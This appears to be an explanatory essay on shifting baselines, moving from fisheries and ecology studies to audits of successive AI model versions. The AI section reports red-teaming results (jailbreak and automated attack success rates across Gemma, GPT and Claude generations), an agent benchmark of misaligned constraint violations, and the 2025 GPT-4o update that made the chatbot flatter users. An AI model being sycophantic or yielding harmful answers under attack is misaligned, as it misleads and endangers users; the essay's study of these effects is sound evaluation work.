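# Shifting baselines: how gradual degradation goes unnoticed, and how fixed reference points reveal it

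## What a shifting baseline is

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that changes along with the thing it is used to judge. If a fish stock shrinks over a century and each observer compares it only with the stock they knew in their youth, each sees a modest loss and nobody sees the full decline. The idea comes from fisheries science, and ecologists have since applied it to forests, birds, water and climate. It fits any system that changes in steps while observers keep updating their idea of normal. AI models are one example, because developers keep replacing them with new versions and tend to test each version against the last.

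### Pauly's paper of 1995

Daniel Pauly described shifting baselines in his own profession, fisheries science, in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). As the ecologists Soga and Gaston summarise his point in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of their careers as the unaffected condition, and they judge later catches against it. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and these smaller stocks become the new baseline. Over several generations, the profession gets used to the loss of whole species.

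Suppose, for example, that three generations of scientists each watch a stock fall by 30 per cent during their working lives. Each generation correctly reports a loss of 30 per cent, but the stock now stands at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, of its original size, so the total loss is about 66 per cent. Pauly wrote in a later essay for The Solutions Journal that people can see how much has gone only by combining the declines that successive generations noted.

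Trained scientists probably start from such a late date because most long-running records of nature are fairly recent, not because they are careless. Soga and Gaston cite an analysis of European biodiversity monitoring which found that most schemes began late in the 20th century, when human impacts had already passed half of their current magnitude. Scientists with no earlier figures have little to go on except what they have seen themselves.

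The late starting point then affects policy. Pauly mentions laws that require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of, say, 20 years before, although fishing had already depleted it by then. A manager who meets such a target has only made the stock slightly less depleted, but may well consider the job done. Soga and Gaston cite other researchers' work on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, which people had been exploiting since before the 16th century and where fish had declined over a long period. The planners of a protected area there still set its conservation targets from present-day data alone.

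This is why Pauly's title begins with anecdotes. An old fisherman's recollection or a traveller's remark about the size of a catch may be the only record from before the surveys. Years later, Pauly discussed the problem with the writer George Monbiot in *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, published by the marine conservation group Oceana. He argued that fighting the loss of knowledge about the past requires information from the past, which many fisheries scientists dismiss as anecdotal.

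Reluctance to use fishing stories as evidence is understandable, because people remember remarkable catches, forget empty nets, and rarely mention how many boats went out or for how long. Estimates based on these stories will have wide margins of error. But if the stories are left out, the first year of the survey becomes the baseline by default, as if little had changed before then. A rough figure for 1900 may be a better guide to the total loss than an exact figure for 1980.

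### The basic terms

A *baseline*, or reference point, is the state or standard against which someone judges a later state. It can be a past condition, such as the cod stock of 1950, or a requirement, such as 75 correct answers out of 100. In *shifting baseline syndrome*, what people accept as normal changes gradually because each generation or observer judges from the state it has known.

*Drift* here means a change in a system's behaviour that builds up over many small steps, for better or for worse. (Terminology note: engineers also use the word for measuring instruments that go slowly out of true. That is a different thing, and the term for it below is always "instrumental drift".)

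A *predecessor comparison* judges a new version only against the one before it. A *fixed anchor* is a reference that someone keeps unchanged, such as a stored model, a frozen test set, saved answers or a written limit. In an invented example, six successive software versions score 80, 78, 76, 74, 72 and 70 on the same test. Each predecessor comparison shows a loss of only two points, which a reviewer could easily put down to noise, but comparing the sixth version with version 1 as the fixed anchor shows a loss of ten.

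An anchor shows the total change since its own date, but not whether that change is bad. Soga and Gaston state that no single baseline is "correct" or "desirable", and that finding an appropriate one is hard. An anchor set in 1900, for example, doesn't show fish stocks as they were before fishing, because people were already fishing by then.

Sometimes the change is clearly good. Pauly's example is smoking in enclosed public places, which was everywhere in the 1960s. Young people now can hardly imagine anyone tolerating it, and Pauly is glad that the norm changed and most people forgot the old one. Soga and Gaston call it "lifting baselines" when the environment improves and expectations rise with it. The mechanism is the same as in a decline, but people underestimate how much has improved.

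### Two ways of forgetting

Conservation researchers distinguish two forms of the syndrome. In *generational amnesia*, older people's knowledge of the past state does not pass to younger people. The older people may remember it well, but they retire or die, or nobody asks them. In *personal amnesia*, a person lives through the change but loses track of it, either by forgetting the earlier state or by updating their idea of what was normal. Soga and Gaston's short definition covers both forms, since it attributes the changing norm to a lack of "experience, memory and/or knowledge" of the past condition.

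Japan's forests, which Soga and Gaston describe, illustrate the generational form. Five or ten generations ago, most of the landscape was old-growth forest. Timber plantations and other modified forests spread a little further with each generation, and by 2000 they had replaced a large part of it. Because forest covers more than 70 per cent of the country, people born there recently have good reason to think of it as thickly wooded, and since they have only known the modified forest, they don't notice the loss.

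The two forms have different signs and different remedies. Where knowledge is not passed on, older people describe a richer past than younger people do. Researchers can detect this by comparing age groups, and correct it by recording what older people know before that knowledge is lost. Where individuals have revised their own memories, old and young may agree and both be wrong, so asking older people does not help. Only a record from the time, such as a dated count, a photograph or a diary, can show what conditions were like.

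A shifting baseline also requires that the state has really changed. Soga and Gaston treat environmental degradation as a precondition of the syndrome, not as one of its causes, which they identify as missing data and people's loss of contact and familiarity with nature. If older fishers say that the sea used to be full but good records show a steady stock, it is the older fishers who are mistaken. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) found that older people held the higher baseline in 55 of 64 classifiable measures, but such an age gap demonstrates a shifted baseline only together with independent evidence of what happened to the fish, the birds or the rain.

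Some related terms have different meanings. Creeping normality is the broader process in which people accept a large change because it arrives in small steps, even if they still remember the start. Normalization of deviance is an organisation's growing tolerance of departures from its own rules after earlier ones did no visible harm. The boiling frog, which supposedly sits still in slowly heated water, is only a figure of speech.

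### System, judge and instrument

So far the account has had two moving parts, a stock that shrinks and an observer whose idea of normal shrinks with it. In practice there is a third, because observers seldom look at a system directly. They look at a measurement of it. It helps to keep the three apart:

- The *system* is the thing under judgement, such as a fish stock or a piece of software.
- The *instrument* is whatever produces the reading: a survey net, a thermometer, a set of test questions.
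- The *judge* is the person or body that decides whether the reading is good enough.

Each of them can change while the others stay the same. For instruments, metrology (the science of measurement) has an established term, instrumental drift. JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift*, the entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as a continuous or incremental change in what an instrument indicates, caused by changes in the instrument's own properties. A note adds that it is unrelated to any change in the quantity being measured. A kitchen scale with a worn spring shows a different weight for the same bag of flour. The change is "not necessarily in the same direction", according to Electropedia's *drift* (2001), the definition in the international electrotechnical dictionary. Replacing an instrument is not drift in this strict sense, but it can also shift a record, in a single jump.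 If a survey ship gets a better net, the catch per haul goes up even if the sea holds no more fish than before.

The effect on a verdict is simple to write down. Let $q$ be the true quality of the system, $e$ the error of the instrument and $s$ the standard that the judge applies. The system passes if the margin

$$m = q + e - s$$

is zero or more. Between two dates the margin changes by

$$\Delta m = \Delta q + \Delta e - \Delta s.$$

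Someone who knows only the verdicts, or even the exact margins, can't work out the three terms that determine $m$. A change in any of them could change $m$, and two can change without affecting $m$ if their changes cancel.

The table illustrates this with invented scores for an imaginary program that answers 100 questions. A version's "true quality" is the score it would get on the original test, marked in the original way. Version 1 had a true quality of 80 and a test reading of 80, so it cleared the judge's pass mark of 75 by five points. The rows show six possible situations when version 6 comes out.

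| What has changed since version 1 | True quality | Test reading | Pass mark | Margin | Verdict on version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 | 75 | +5 | Pass, correctly |
| System got worse | 70 | 70 | 75 | −5 | Fail, correctly |
| System got worse, judge got more lenient | 70 | 70 | 65 | +5 | Pass, decline hidden |
| System got worse, test got easier | 70 | 80 | 75 | +5 | Pass, decline hidden |
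| Judge got stricter | 80 | 80 | 85 | −5 | Fail, decline imitated |
| Test got harder | 80 | 70 | 75 | −5 | Fail, decline imitated |

Three different situations produce a pass by five points, and another three produce a fail by five. In Pauly's case, the system declines and the judge becomes more lenient. This case is particularly awkward because the judge becomes lenient by getting used to the declining system, so the errors do not average out over time as random ones might. An easier test hides a decline just as well, even if nobody's norms change. When the judge gets stricter or the test gets harder, people will complain of a deterioration that never took place. The lifting baseline is not in the table, but it follows from the same formula. If quality and the pass mark both rise by ten points, the margin stays at five and the verdicts do not show the improvement.

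The solution is to hold two of the three fixed, or at least to measure how much they have changed. Suppose the examiners kept version 1's answers and now put them through the current test procedure and the current judge. The answers are the same, so if they passed then and fail now, the marking or the judge has changed. To find out which, the examiners need a further check, such as giving the judge a fixed set of readings and asking again which are good enough.

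With AI, all of this can happen within a year. New versions appear every few months or even weeks, and the old ones soon become unavailable for comparison. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four language models for bias in September 2025. By the autumn of 2026, their providers had retired two, withdrawn one from the access route that the audit had used, and scheduled the last for shutdown. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one model to its successor, so a tester who typed the old name got the new model. When a reviewer changes jobs, their memory of earlier versions goes with them, and their replacement starts from the current version, much as Pauly's young scientists did. Reviewers who stay may shift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026)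 found that visitors to a public comparison site grew harsher towards chatbots that had not changed. Developers and researchers also leave much of the scoring to a *judge model*, an AI model that scores the outputs of others, and then the judge and the instrument can be the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that when the operators of automated research pipelines replaced the judge model with a newer release, identical research proposals received different scores.

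## What studies in fisheries and ecology found

Ten years after Pauly's paper, his idea was widely accepted, but nobody had yet tested it with numbers.

### Three generations of fishers

For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers of three generations in 11 Mexican communities. Fish populations in the gulf had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years. The researchers asked each fisher which once-abundant species and once-productive fishing sites were now depleted, and how many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, they had caught on their best day ever.

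Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted sites. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many grouper as young fishers had on theirs. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each).

Differences in time at sea explain part of the gap. Someone who has fished for 50 years has had more opportunity to watch a species disappear than someone who has fished for five. They are also likely to report a better best day, because the best of 5,000 trips will usually beat the best of 500 even if the stock never changes. This probably can't explain a 25-fold gap on its own, but it means the figure is not an estimate of how far the stock fell.

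Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues also compared how fast each generation had seen species and sites decline, and found no sign that the decline had slowed for the young. Young fishers were apparently living through much the same decline as their elders, but had seen less of it. The better evidence for a shifted baseline is that few young fishers appreciated that large species had once been common or that sites near the shore had once been productive. Older people still remembered both, but their knowledge had not reached the young.

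Comparing fishers' views of change since the same date reduces the effect of career length. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* did this for the period since 1970, and older fishers again tended to report greater relative declines. Fishers too young to have been at sea in 1970 had to rely mostly on what others had told them.

### When an age gap counts as evidence

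Sarah Papworth and colleagues, in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), set a test for diagnosing the syndrome. Researchers must have independent evidence of real change and compare people's perceptions with it.

Interviews alone cannot show whether fishers have judged a change in catches correctly. Suppose old fishers say that catches have halved and young fishers say that nothing has changed. If good records also show that catches halved, the young fishers have missed the decline. If the records show no change, the old fishers are misremembering, which psychologists call a memory illusion. If the records show a fall of 90 per cent, both groups have underestimated the loss, though the older group's baseline is closer to the truth.

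Many studies can't distinguish these cases. In *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013) reviewed 84 studies that compared what different age groups knew about useful plants. They counted a study as evidence of the syndrome if younger people knew less and the study mentioned that plants or other resources were declining. Fifty-four per cent qualified, but the mention of a decline was usually anecdotal, such as a villager's remark or the researcher's own impression. Another 37 per cent provided no evidence, mostly because they had no information on whether the plants had become scarcer. Hanazaki and colleagues point out that learning takes time, so older people would probably know more plants even in a forest that had never changed.

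People can also judge a change differently even when they know the same things about it. *Fishers’ Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* makes this distinction for small-scale fishers in north-eastern Brazil. A young fisher who calls the catch "fine" may know that it used to be bigger.

Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014), in *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, came much closer to meeting Papworth's test. They interviewed 214 fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, in south-eastern Brazil, and compared the answers with landing records and underwater fish counts. Line fishermen with less than 16 years' experience named 2.0 overexploited species on average. Those with 16 to 30 years named 5.5, and those with more than 30 years named 10.5. Spearfishermen and beach-net fishermen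 showed a similar pattern. Experienced fishermen also listed more species that people once threw back and now catch on purpose. Among the spearfishermen, only beginners named surgeonfish as a target.

The records showed a decline, as the older men had reported. Line fishermen put a good day's catch of bluefish at about 1,200 kg in the 1960s and 370 kg at the time of the study, a fall of about 70 per cent. Landings per hour of fishing also trended downwards between 1992 and 2008, but varied widely, from 14.2 tonnes in 1996 to 0.3 in 2004. In the underwater counts, groupers became scarcer, and one species of parrotfish had not appeared since 1995. Because these records begin some 30 years after the oldest memories, they confirm that fish were declining but can't be used to check the 1,200 kg figure.

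A long record can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status*, a study of groupers and other large fish in a lagoon system in north-western Mexico, found that catch volumes had risen by 225 per cent in 13 years. Over four decades, however, the maximum weight that fishers reported had fallen by 57 per cent, and the evidence as a whole pointed to a decline in some species. Only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic fall in the population. Total catch alone would have made their memories seem wrong, because it depends on fishing effort as well as fish numbers.

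### Archives that supplied the missing reference

Some usable records were made for other purposes. In Key West, Florida, customers of charter fishing boats have posed beside their catch for decades. The ecologist Loren McClenachan measured the trophy fish in photographs taken there between 1956 and 2007, and estimated that their average weight had fallen from about 20 kg to 2.3 kg. Large groupers dominated the early photographs and the fish of 2007 were mostly small snappers, but the price of a trip had not fallen to match.

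A visitor in 2007 could compare their catch only with others from that week, and by that standard it may have been very good. The photographs allow a comparison with earlier catches, and nobody can revise them as expectations change. They show only the fish that customers chose to display, so a change in fishing grounds or in the rules about which fish people may keep could account for some of the difference. But average weight fell roughly ninefold, so a decline would probably remain even after large corrections for these changes.

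For the Gulf of California, Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) went back much further, to the diaries and reports of travellers from the 16th to the 19th century. These accounts predate the memory of any living fisher and help reconstruct the gulf's history, including the collapse of a pearl oyster fishery that had lasted two millennia. Sáenz-Arroyo argues that reviewing such reports should be a prerequisite for deciding how to manage marine ecosystems today.

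Without historical records, people may not recognise a symptom of decline. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* reports that snapper in New Zealand shifted from low-salinity estuary nurseries towards saltier marine waters as the estuaries degraded. The lack of historical data had hidden this change, so the absence of young snapper from important nursery habitats that people regard as healthy looked like a paradox.

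### The review of 73 studies

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 review by Soga and Gaston. They found 73 studies, from 30 countries, that compared the environmental baselines of people of different ages and met their criteria. Four of the studies measured two kinds of perception each, which gave 77 measures. Of these, 64 pointed clearly in one direction or the other, and in 55 of those 64 (85.9 per cent), older people held the higher baseline.

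| Subject | All measures | Older people higher | Younger people higher | Unclear | Older higher, as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resource depletion, mainly fisheries | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 77.4% |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Too few to test |
| All | 77 | 55 | 9 | 13 | 85.9% |

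The studies differed too much in design for Soga and Gaston to pool their results, so they used vote counting. Each measure counted as one vote for whichever age group held the higher baseline, regardless of the size of the gap or its statistical significance. Where a study reported several results for one measure, they classed the measure as unclear unless more than 70 per cent of those results pointed the same way. If each direction were equally likely, 64 votes would split about 32 to 32, and a sign test shows that a split as uneven as the observed 55 to 9 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the larger share runs from 75.0 to 93.4 per cent.

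So age gaps in this direction are common, but vote counting cannot show how large they are, because it gives a survey of 2,000 farmers with a barely visible gap the same weight as a survey of 50 fishers with a fivefold gap. The size of the gap varies widely between studies. In an Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and availability was more than 70 per cent lower in the younger generations than in the older ones. Other studies found almost no difference.

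The percentage also leaves out the unclear cases. When they are included, older people held the higher baseline in 55 of 77 measures, or 71 per cent. For climate, the share drops to 24 of 42, or 57 per cent.

The result is much clearer for fish than for climate, partly because fish stocks have collapsed in many places, and because farmers whose harvest depends on rain may notice a change in it at any age. But Soga and Gaston also suspect publication bias, since fisheries researchers often set out specifically to find an age gap, and those who found none may not have published. The most impressive figure in the table, 22 out of 23, therefore calls for the most caution.

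The studies were of moderate quality, with an average score of 2.0 out of 5 on a standard scale. None compared the people who answered with the people who didn't, and only about half looked at at least one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the differences. In 60 of the 77 measures, the respondents were fishers, farmers or others who make their living from natural resources, so it is hard to know whether office workers or government scientists would answer the same way.

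Most of the studies also fail Papworth's test because they lack detailed records of past conditions at the site. Soga and Gaston think memory illusions are unlikely to have had a strong effect, since almost all the studies took place where the environment was degrading. Their argument is fair for the direction of change, but an old farmer in a drying region can still misremember how much it rained in 1975. Every study in the review also interviewed people at a single point in time, and nobody has followed a population for decades to see whether its baseline falls.

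### The Dogger Bank

*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (Whitehead and Hare, 2025) describes how the UK government's nature adviser, the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, set restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The committee drew up the objectives in 2012 from the previous ten years of data. Historical records show vast ecological changes there since the early 19th century, but the committee did not account for those two centuries of loss or consider restoring the fish communities.

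The baseline shifted because of the data the committee chose, and this could have happened even if no member had forgotten anything. It will keep shifting as long as planners use a "last ten years" rule. If a stock falls by 10 per cent a decade and each new plan aims for the level of ten years earlier, the target will have dropped to about 35 per cent of the original after a century, without anyone deciding to lower it.

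Planners have reasons to prefer recent data, which tend to be more precise and easier to compare with next year's survey. There is a separate dispute about how far back they should look. It is also unclear how often shifted baselines lead to weak targets. Soga and Gaston cite several papers suggesting that they do, and a study of managers of UK nature reserves as a possible exception. They say researchers should next assess the effect on conservation efforts.

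### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that a degraded environment does not always produce a shifted baseline. da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, studied two communities in north-eastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and the other beside a guarded one. They expected a wider gap between age groups beside the degraded forest. More than 200 adults listed the medicinal plants they knew, and most also judged whether ten native woody plants had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with the plant. Contrary to the prediction, perceptions of change were fairly stable across age groups.

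This is weaker evidence against the syndrome than it looks. Respondents each looked back to their own early years and could answer only "increase", "decrease" or "no change", so a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old may both answer "decrease" while remembering very different amounts of forest. Two communities are also too few to separate the effect of the forest from the effects of other differences between them.

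The researchers also traced who had taught whom about the plants, and these networks looked more resilient beside the protected forest. That fits the Gulf of California result, where the young lacked knowledge that their elders still had. If older people keep teaching younger ones, a baseline may survive among people who never saw the original state.

Whitehead and Hare mainly examine what happens once nobody has any experience left to pass on. Lynx and wolves have been absent from Scotland for at least 300 years. Some enthusiasts for bringing them back overstate how well the animals would control deer, and some opponents treat them as a threat to the existence of livestock farming. Whitehead and Hare cite research from Spain, where pragmatic views were common in areas that had never lost their wolves and more opposed views prevailed where wolves had died out. They propose a theory without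 testing it, but they suggest that a lost baseline isn't always replaced by a lower one. People may imagine a past that was better or worse than the real one.

### What carries over to other systems

Much of this applies to anything people judge repeatedly while it changes, including software and AI models. A reviewer who joined a year ago and one who joined five years ago may report very different losses, and both may be right about what they saw. Asking both about change since a fixed date makes their answers easier to compare. Papworth's test also applies to complaints that a product has got worse. The Dogger Bank case shows that replacing opinions with data does not help much if the data cover only the recent past.

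The figure of 85.9 per cent comes from surveys made mostly among fishers and farmers, so it can't be used as the probability that a software reviewer will miss a decline. There may also be no decline to miss. Most of these studies took place where researchers had good reason to think that nature was deteriorating, whereas a new version of a program may be better at some tasks and worse at others.

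Forgetting probably works differently in software too. Reviewers may have used the earlier version themselves but never compared it with the current one. A developer who has kept an old version can also run it today and give it the same test as the new one, whereas ecologists can't go back and sample the sea of 1900.

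## What has been measured across successive AI versions

Several research groups have run successive AI models through the same tests. The results can show whether the models drift, and whether they decline slowly, as the fish stocks did. Successive versions differ a great deal, but scores rise about as often as they fall, and the changes tend to be abrupt.

### Four model families over three generations

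*The Moving Target* (2026), the most systematic audit so far, tested three successive generations from each of four families of openly available chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each of the 12 models answered 200 questions from each of five tests, which cover truthfulness, social bias, stereotypes, toxic language and needless refusal of harmless requests. Because a model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, the audit used three prompt templates for each test, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored answers.

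From one generation to the next, scores moved by 8.0 percentage points on average. Some movement would happen by chance even if nothing had changed, so the auditors calculated a no-drift reference of 2.2 points, the average gap expected between two scores if both generations had the same underlying success rate. As a rough check, two models that each have a 50 per cent chance of getting any of 600 answers right will differ by about 2.3 points on average. The observed movement was between three and four times what chance would produce. The average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when the auditors left out any one test or family, or scored more strictly. Growth in model size doesn't explain the movement, since the average was still 7.7 points where the size had stayed the same.

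The reference is approximate because it treats all answers as independent, although both generations faced the same questions and each question came up three times. These two simplifications push the figure in opposite directions, and the auditors couldn't calculate a more exact one because they had stored only totals. Four of the five tests were non-standard variants. The auditors do not extend their findings to larger models or to commercial ones that outsiders can access only through the provider.

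An average of absolute changes ignores whether scores rose or fell, so it can't show decline. If a model scores 60, its successor 68 and the next one 60 again, the mean absolute change is eight points, even though the last model scores the same as the first. In the audit, scores fell in 19 of the 40 steps from one generation to the next (four families, five tests, two steps each). From the first generation to the third, 13 of the 20 series of scores rose and seven fell, with an average gain of 4.7 points.

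Four series fell at both steps, which is about what one would expect without any trend. If the three scores in each series came in random order, one series in six would fall twice, or about three in 20. One of the four was Gemma's truthfulness score, which fell from 44.8 to 35.2 to 29.7, a total loss of 15 points. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would have shown this decline, without keeping the first Gemma model as a fixed reference, because the two losses of 9.6 and 5.5 points were both well above the average chance gap.

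### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Before this audit, in 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, the model behind its paid version, had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions that OpenAI had released in March and June of that year. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
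|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts "happy numbers" (a type of whole number) in a range correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same code, with surrounding text and formatting removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers multi-step factual questions correctly inside a software agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
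| Answers sensitive questions that it should decline | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions, with a known trick for bypassing safeguards | 78% | 31% |

The older GPT-3.5 often moved the other way, and its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Randomness can't account for changes of this size. In an opinion survey, GPT-3.5's June answers differed from its March answers on 27 per cent of the questions, whereas two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8 per cent (March) or 7.0 per cent (June).

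Most of the argument was about the prime-number test. The first version of the paper used only primes, and Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem ...*, reported for Fortune that accuracy had fallen from 98 per cent to 2. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test containing only primes, this change in the default answer looks like the loss of a skill.

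Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers to their test, which produced the table's figures of 84.0 per cent for March and 51.1 per cent for June. The June figure is close to the 50 per cent that a model would score by answering "composite" every time. The March figure seems to depend on which composites the testers chose. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in five, and the March version could recognise those. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, and on their set all the versions did about equally badly. The measured decline between the two versions is therefore enormous, large or almost nil, depending on the numbers in the test.

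The result for code is similar. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as delivered, but more of the programs themselves were correct. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, which is what it can do, and its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that the paper contained no evidence that its capability had fallen. This seems right for the tasks they examined, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't help a company whose software suddenly receives code that it can't run. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

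Comparing two versions three months apart can't show whether a change is gradual. *ChatLog* (2023) is more useful here because it tested ChatGPT repeatedly during that year. A reading comprehension score fell from 58.1 per cent in March to 48.2 in April. Results then stayed stable through May, and the next notable change came between June and July. On a test of recognising emotions, the score rose from 24.9 per cent in June to 28.9 in July and was back at 25.1 in September. ChatGPT seems to have changed when its maker updated it and stayed much the same in between.

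### Safety behaviour over several versions

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four commercial model families on the same 726 prompts. Professional testers wrote the prompts to elicit harmful answers, and half included images. Human annotators supplied 82,256 ratings of the answers. The share of prompts that succeeded rose from 19 per cent for GPT-4o to 27 per cent for GPT-5, and from 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 per cent for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39 to 34 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models.

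The group of annotators changed, with 17 people rating the older models and 12 rating the newer ones. If the second group had only been stricter, all four rates should have risen, but two fell, so strictness alone can't explain the changes. A more serious problem is that the paper's text gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models than its table does. Both sets of figures show an overall increase for these two families, but its size is uncertain. The newer models in both families also refused to answer less often, which may account for part of the increase.

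Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, give a similarly mixed result. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their successors on the same scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five pairs and rose in four. Several changes were within sampling noise. The paper's claim that safety can regress is based on the increases in the Grok and GPT families.

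These two studies cover only one version change per model family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) covers four generations of Gemma. A program searched for prompts that would draw harmful answers from each model, and a separate AI model judged whether it had succeeded. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three runs of the search.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
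|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest generation to attack and Gemma 4 was the hardest. All three runs on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With so few runs, even results that don't overlap can't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so Mitra calls the pattern directional. The same pattern also appeared, at lower rates, with 400 standard prompts that the program had not adapted to the model.

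The row for misinformation is the most relevant to shifting baselines. A reviewer who compared Gemma 4 only with Gemma 3, which was unusually bad, would see a real fall from 80 to 53 per cent and might well report that the problem was on its way to being solved. But the rate has risen about sevenfold since Gemma 1.

The figure of 53 per cent is uncertain, though. The rate varied widely between the three runs, and when Mitra had a larger model check a sample of the judge's verdicts, the two agreed on only six of nine misinformation cases. The overall rates also depend on the definition of success, and were two to three times as high in the first version of the paper, where Mitra counted every answer that was not a refusal.

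*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similarly irregular changes in AI models that graded essays. Their severity jumped at each of five version changes, in no consistent direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of release testing concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained right away that it praised them excessively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

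The update had passed its review. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds that people preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

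Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, had said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on this point, but in both, the company chose to rely on favourable numbers over the impressions of a few experts.

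None of those numbers measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems but had no such test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The user comparisons couldn't replace such a test, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

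This was a sudden change that the public noticed within days, and it shows a gap in release testing rather than slow drift. A fixed anchor would not have been enough to prevent it, because running the same tests on the original GPT-4o of May 2024 would only have given OpenAI an older set of scores that did not measure sycophancy either.

The rollback that followed comes closer to a shifting baseline. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. A new candidate could therefore have been less sycophantic than the restored model but more sycophantic than the model from a year earlier.

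Even so, only two updates, about a month apart, are known to have had the problem, and OpenAI's leaders had received strange emails from users as early as March. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the model's launch. Neither OpenAI's longer account nor the newspaper's investigation includes sycophancy scores for them, so outsiders can't tell whether the sycophancy had been building up for a year or first appeared in the spring.

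### The missing case

None of these studies contains a clear AI counterpart to Pauly's fisheries, where a large total loss was made up of steps too small to notice. Gemma's truthfulness scores fell twice, but in steps large enough to see. Its misinformation rate rose in two steps, then partly came down. GPT-4o has no published series.

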